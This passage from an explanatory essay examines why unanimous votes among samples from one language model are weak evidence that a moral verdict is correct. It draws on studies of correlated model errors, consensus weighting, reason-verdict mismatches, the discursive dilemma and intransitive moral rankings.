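If a survey of people exists, the report should name the group behind the figure, because an average can hide opposite views within a population. In a hypothetical example from Wu and Bodhwani, 80% of one group and 20% of another group of equal size favour an option, and a model reverses the two figures. The model matches the overall split of 50 to 50 but is wrong about both groups. The Reddit figures have a similar limit, because they describe people who chose to comment on a forum, and the user's family or community may divide quite differently.

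## What agreement among samples is evidence for

If fifteen samples on the tea story all find no one at fault, it is tempting to conclude that no one was. The argument for that conclusion has three steps:

1. The model reasoned through the story many times and reached the same verdict each time.
2. When separate reasoners reach the same verdict, their agreement is evidence that the verdict is right.
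3. So the verdict is probably right.

A developer can check whether samples agree by counting how many give the same answer. In many groups of people, agreement is evidence that the answer is right. Whether the same holds for samples from one model depends on whether they are independent of each other in the way that those people's judgments are.

### When agreement is evidence

If two strangers report the same number plate after a crash, the plate is almost certainly right, because two people who misread it would probably misread it differently. Agreement is evidence for a verdict to the extent that it would have been less likely if the verdict were wrong:

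$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{agree})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{agree})} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(\text{agree}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{agree}\mid\text{wrong})}$$

The last fraction is very large for the two strangers. For samples from one model, it can be close to 1, because a model with a strong tendency towards a wrong verdict repeats it as often as it would repeat a right one.

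Suppose a model answers questions that have two possible verdicts. On 80% of the questions it gives the right verdict in nine samples out of ten, and on the other 20% it gives the wrong verdict in nine out of ten. A single sample is then right 74% of the time. The table compares the model with people who are also right 74% of the time but whose mistakes are independent.

| Answers, all agreeing | Chance that the samples are right | Chance that the people are right |
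|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 74% |
| 3 | 79.9% | 95.8% |
| 5 | 80.0% | 99.5% |
| 15 | 80.0% | over 99.9% |

The second column stops at 80% because that is the share of questions on which the model tends to give the right answer. Three matching samples justify nearly as much confidence as any larger number would. To judge how far to trust a unanimous vote, a developer needs to know how often this model's firm verdicts are right on similar questions, which can't be learned by sampling one question again. The figures in the column for people are too high, because real people share some of their mistakes.

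Models sometimes repeat an error across samples when answering trivia questions. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) checked whether three further samples supported a model's answer. All three supported four of DeepSeek's nine wrong answers and two of Claude Sonnet's eight. Agreement was still somewhat informative, since right answers had more support than wrong ones in 77% to 79% of comparisons, counting ties as half. But asking the model how confident it was was a better guide to correctness. These figures are all rough because there were so few errors.

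*When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) proves conditions under which high agreement rules out a wrong majority. If no single wrong answer accounts for more than a third of a model's mistakes on a question, any answer with a true share above one third must be right. The threshold rises to one half if a wrong answer can account for up to half of the mistakes. No level of agreement is enough when there are only two possible verdicts, because every mistake is then the same wrong answer. A developer using five verdicts would first have to measure how the model's mistakes are spread across the wrong answers, using questions with known answers.

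### A panel of people and one person asked again

Five people who judge the tea story may share a language and a culture, so their mistakes may overlap too. But one may have had panic attacks, another may have lived with a controlling partner, and a third may have read the story more carefully than the rest. If they still agree, that suggests the verdict doesn't depend on those differences. The Condorcet jury theorem describes how much such a group can gain from voting.

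Fifteen samples come from the same weights, training data and prompt, and differ only in the words drawn at random. If the training data contained few accounts by people with severe anxiety, that gap affects all fifteen.

Agreement among samples is more like a friend hearing the same story on five mornings and giving the same answer each time. Her answers show that she has a settled opinion, but they still count as only one opinion. In one respect the samples are better evidence of a settled opinion than her answers are, because each sample is generated without access to the others, while she may remember what she said on Monday and want to be consistent.

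On the other hand, the friend can learn something between Monday and Friday. She might talk to her sister, notice that she had misunderstood the story, or start to feel uneasy about her answer. If she still gives the same verdict, she has kept it through a week in which she could have found reasons to change it. The model gets no new information between samples. Each chain of thought may contain a different objection, but only one the model could already produce from that prompt.

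### Agreement between different models

Polling models from different companies looks more like consulting a panel, and it works well on some tasks. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) tested four models from different families on 530 mathematics problems and 198 science questions. Their unanimous answers were marked wrong on none of the mathematics problems and six of the science questions. In two of those six, the models were right, but the automatic marking had rejected the format of their answer. The other four are about 2% of the science questions, although the error rate among unanimous answers must be higher if the panel often disagreed. In all four, the models had made the same mistake for the same reason.

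Errors overlap much more on other material. When models got a question wrong in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model, even though for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. The comparison is a little unfair to voting, because identifying the best model requires an answer key, which disputed moral questions don't have.

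Choosing models from different companies may not make their votes much more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied models that judge other models' work and found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. Mixing leading commercial models with open-weight ones gave the most independent information. In up to 28% of comparisons between two systems, a test that treated every vote as independent found a significant winner, while a test that allowed for correlated votes did not.

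On moral questions, researchers have used agreement between models mainly to build a reference verdict. In *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues combined scores from several models, all now old, on 42,501 Reddit dilemmas. Their method works as follows:

1. GPT-4o mini reduces each post to a short neutral summary.
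2. Each model scores how acceptable the act is, from 0 to 1, under five headings: justice, virtue, deontology, utilitarianism and common sense.
3. A statistical procedure assumes that each act is either acceptable or unacceptable under each heading. It estimates which scores each model tends to give to acceptable acts and which to unacceptable ones.
4. The procedure uses those estimates to recalculate the probability that each act is acceptable, giving more weight to models whose scores separate the two groups clearly. It repeats the third and fourth steps until the numbers settle.

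A test of the weighting included a fake model that answered 0 or 1 at random. With a plain average, the fake model matched the consensus better than any real model did, because its extreme scores pulled the average towards them. The weighted method gave it little influence.

However, the weights don't measure whether a model is right. A model earns a high weight by fitting the pattern in the group's scores, so one with a correct but unusual view would get a low weight. Yuan and colleagues say they value coherence over correctness because social dilemmas rarely have objectively correct answers. They also distinguish reasonable dissent from misunderstanding, but the calculation uses only the scores, so it can't separate the two.

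Yuan and colleagues then adjusted how Llama2-13B, the model furthest from the consensus, represents the words for two of the theories. Its agreement with the group's verdicts on deontology rose from 38 to 59 on a scale of 0 to 100. This may help make models consistent, but once a developer has trained a model to agree, its agreement is no longer separate evidence. A group of four Llama models had no firm consensus to learn, and the same training lowered agreement. Yuan and colleagues count that as a strength, because the method did not invent a consensus. They also concede that, without a correct answer to compare with, it remains an open question what makes one moral consensus better than another.

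### What the vote share does show

The vote share is still a sound measure of what the model is disposed to say. Suppose a hospital runs its kidney scenario fifteen times and the model picks the non-smoker every time. Whether or not that choice is right, the hospital can predict what the next doctor who enters the same text will probably see. Regulators and developers often need this kind of information, but it applies only to the wording, temperature and model version that they tested.

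Agreement on a bad verdict also shows that the verdict is not an occasional slip. If a model gives a shocking answer in all fifteen samples, the cause lies in the prompt or in what the model learned.

The vote share can also be evidence that a verdict is correct, if the developer knows how often the model's firm verdicts are right. Human labels can provide that figure for clear-cut moral cases, but not for disputed ones.

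### Whether the samples give different reasons

Fifteen samples could support a verdict better than one if they gave different arguments for it. If one sample condemns a lie because it broke a promise and another because it hurt someone, the verdict does not depend on which reason matters more. The support then comes from the arguments, which someone has to read and assess. A single sample that gave both reasons would provide just as much support.

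Some evidence suggests that models' moral reasoning sounds similar from case to case. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, including whether a man may steal a drug to save his dying wife. Other models then sorted more than 600 replies into psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment, through following social rules, to applying universal principles.

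About 86% of the replies landed in the top two stages, a share that Kasat and colleagues put at roughly 20% for people. The average stage ranged only from 5.28 to 5.61 across dilemmas, and a measure of consistency across them was above 0.90. They call this "moral ventriloquism", meaning that models have learned how mature moral reasoning sounds without going through the development behind it.

The stages are too coarse to show whether the reasons were the same. One reply could defend the theft by appealing to the right to life, another could condemn it by appealing to the druggist's rights, and both could count as stage 5. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that the finding may be partly circular, because the top stages resemble the language that companies train models to use. The consistency figure is also hard to interpret, because the main text presents it as a result for each model, but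 the appendix describes a calculation across all the models, which would give only one figure.

Some models also reportedly gave reasons that did not fit their choices. The mismatch was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, which gave high-stage justifications for choices typical of lower stages. This finding also needs caution, since Kohlberg's theory classifies reasons, and a person at any stage might decide for or against the theft. But if a reply's reasons did not lead to its verdict, they add little to the case for that verdict.

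Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, looked at the reasons in more detail. For each of 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one of two groups, they took five samples from most models at temperature 1. Another model labelled the reasons in each reply with 16 categories, such as saving the most lives, protecting the vulnerable or treating everyone equally. The researchers counted half the categories as consequentialist and half as deontological. The score for a set of replies is the share of consequentialist reasons minus the share of deontological ones, so it runs from −1 to 1.

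| Order | Score for reasons | Tendency to save the larger group (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons before the verdict | 0.052 | 0.792 |
| Reasons after the verdict | 0.230 | 0.641 |

Reasons written before the verdict were a nearly even mix of deontological and consequentialist, and were more deontological than those written afterwards. Yet models that reasoned first were more likely to save the larger group, as a consequentialist would usually recommend. This may be partly because treating every life as equal, which counts as a deontological reason here, also favours saving five people over one.

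Models' choices also matched their reasons more closely when the reasons came first. For example, models that often cited the number of lives before deciding tended to save the larger group. Samway and colleagues suggest that explanations written afterwards may satisfy a request for reasons rather than record how the model reached its answer. This is a reason to put the chain of thought before the verdict, as majority voting normally does. But the correlation is across models, so it doesn't show that the reasons in any one chain caused its verdict.

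Every model gave more consequentialist reasons when the groups differed in size and more deontological ones when they were equal. This makes it less likely that models recite the same argument in every case, which the uniform Kohlberg stages might suggest. However, both studies mainly report averages over replies, which don't show whether a model gives the same reason each time it answers the same case.

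A developer could find out how many distinct arguments support a verdict by labelling the reason in each chain before counting the verdicts. If all fifteen chains excuse the narrator of the tea story because he meant well, the developer has only one argument to assess. That argument may fail in every chain if the prompt left out that she had already asked him to stop commenting on what she drinks.

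### When the majority's reasons contradict its verdict

Discarding the reasons can also produce a verdict that conflicts with claims made in most of the samples. Suppose a man told a friend "I'll try to help you move", then stayed at home because his sister had a cold. Suppose also that he did wrong if, and only if, he had made a promise and nothing overrode it. Each of three samples includes an answer on whether his words were a promise, whether the cold was too minor to override it, and therefore whether he did wrong.

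| | Was there a promise? | Did nothing override it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample 1 | yes | yes | wrong |
| Sample 2 | yes | no | not wrong |
| Sample 3 | no | yes | not wrong |
| Majority | yes | yes | not wrong |

The majority answers contradict one another, even though each sample is consistent. According to two of the three samples there was a promise, and according to two of the three nothing overrode it. Together those findings make the act wrong, but the majority verdict is "not wrong".

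This is the discursive dilemma, which legal scholars first noticed in courts with several judges. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) describe three judges who must decide whether a defendant broke a contract. A majority votes to clear the defendant, but in separate votes, majorities find that a valid contract existed and that the defendant's conduct breached it, which would make the defendant liable.

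The problem can arise even when the vote is unanimous. In another of their examples, three employees will each vote to give up a pay rise for a safety device only if they think the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss is bearable. Each employee rejects a different condition, so all three vote against the device, even though two of the three accept each condition. Fifteen samples could likewise all conclude that an act was not wrong, even though most of them rejected each excuse.

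More sampling doesn't remove the conflict. Suppose each sample has an independent 65% chance of answering yes to each of the two questions about the promise, and calls the act wrong only if it answers yes to both. It will then call the act wrong about 42% of the time (0.65 × 0.65). With a very large number of samples, the majority verdict will be "not wrong", even though the majority answer to each question will be "yes".

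List and Pettit prove that the problem goes beyond majority voting. No procedure can meet all of these conditions at once:

- It accepts any combination of individually consistent judgments.
- It gives every voter the same weight.
- It treats every question in the same way, so that the collective answer to each one depends only on the votes on that question.
- Its collective judgments are always complete, free of contradiction, and include whatever follows from them.

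Groups avoid such contradictions by giving up one of the conditions, and a developer has similar options. The developer could give one voter authority by returning a single complete sample, which keeps its reasons and verdict together but loses the benefit of voting. Requiring a larger majority also avoids contradictions but may leave the question open. With three linked questions, each answer needs more than two-thirds of the votes, and no answer in the table reaches that. The problem doesn't arise when voters' views line up along a single scale, but a developer can't count on samples to line up this way.

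The most practical option is to vote on the two questions and derive the verdict from the results. If the samples are right more often than wrong about each question, and their mistakes on the two are independent, a large vote on the questions will lead to the right verdict. A vote on the verdict can still go wrong when both answers should be yes, as the 42% shows. But if most samples mistake "I'll try" for a promise, adding more votes on that question won't correct the mistake. Someone also has to decide which questions to treat as premises, and List and Pettit point out that one person's premise may be another's conclusion. It seems that nobody has tested how often samples from language models split in this way.

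### When an average matches none of the answers

Averaging can also make a model's moral views look more orderly than they are. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested whether five models' choices could fit any ranking of moral wrongs. Choices that fit a ranking must be transitive, so a model that judges cruelty worse than cheating, and cheating worse than disloyalty, must also judge cruelty worse than disloyalty.

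Wasson and colleagues asked five models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick) which of two actions was morally worse. The two actions violated different principles from a list of seven, which included fairness, loyalty and care for others' physical wellbeing. In one pair, a woman throws her cat across the room for scratching the furniture, and an employee jokes with competitors about his company's bad year. Each model judged all 21 possible pairs of principles at six levels of severity and in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in total.

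In 36 of the 60 sets (60%), the wrongs could be ranked so that the model gave at least half its probability to the higher-ranked wrong in every pair. That is far more than chance, since only 0.24% of possible patterns of choices fit a single ranking. But the preferences were mostly weak, and only 8 sets passed when the threshold was raised to 90%.

Another test checked whether a model's answers could come from several consistent rankings, as answers from a group of people with different values would. Only 13 sets passed. This is evidence against the idea that one model's varied answers represent a range of coherent moral outlooks, at least when it answers without reasoning.

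Swapping the order of the two situations changed the ranking, or how the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 cases. At the fifth severity level, Gemini's two rankings were almost exact opposites, agreeing on only one of the 21 pairs. For each of the other 20, Gemini favoured the situation in the same position in both orders.

Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's 12 sets. Four of the five models now had a tidy ranking, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least serious. For three of the four, the averaged ranking didn't match the ranking from any of the model's individual sets. They name those three as GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok in the text, but in the detailed results GPT-5.2's averaged ranking is identical to its ranking at the fourth severity level, so by those results the three are Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok.

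Wasson and colleagues call the clear ranking an artefact of averaging. That may be too strong, because what remains after counterbalancing the order could be a real but weak tendency. Severity may also explain part of the ranking, since people rated the physical harms as worse than the disloyal acts at every level. Either way, the averaged ranking is a poor guide to the answer a user gets from asking one question, with one order and one wording.

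Averaging probabilities across conditions can destroy a ranking as well as create one. In an example from the paper, a model under one condition prefers *x* to *y* with probability 0.9, *y* to *z* with 0.6 and *x* to *z* with 0.9, which gives the ranking *x*, *y*, *z*. Under another condition the probabilities are 0.2, 0.9 and 0, which gives *y*, *z*, *x*. The averages are 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45, which give no ranking because *x* beats *y*, *y* beats *z* and *z* beats *x*.

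The study measured the probabilities of each reply's first token with reasoning switched off and averaged them over severity levels and presentation orders, so it did not test majority voting over chains of thought. Pooling votes over several wordings also mixes conditions, but repeatedly sampling one prompt does not. Wasson and colleagues leave open whether reasoning before the answer would make the choices more orderly.
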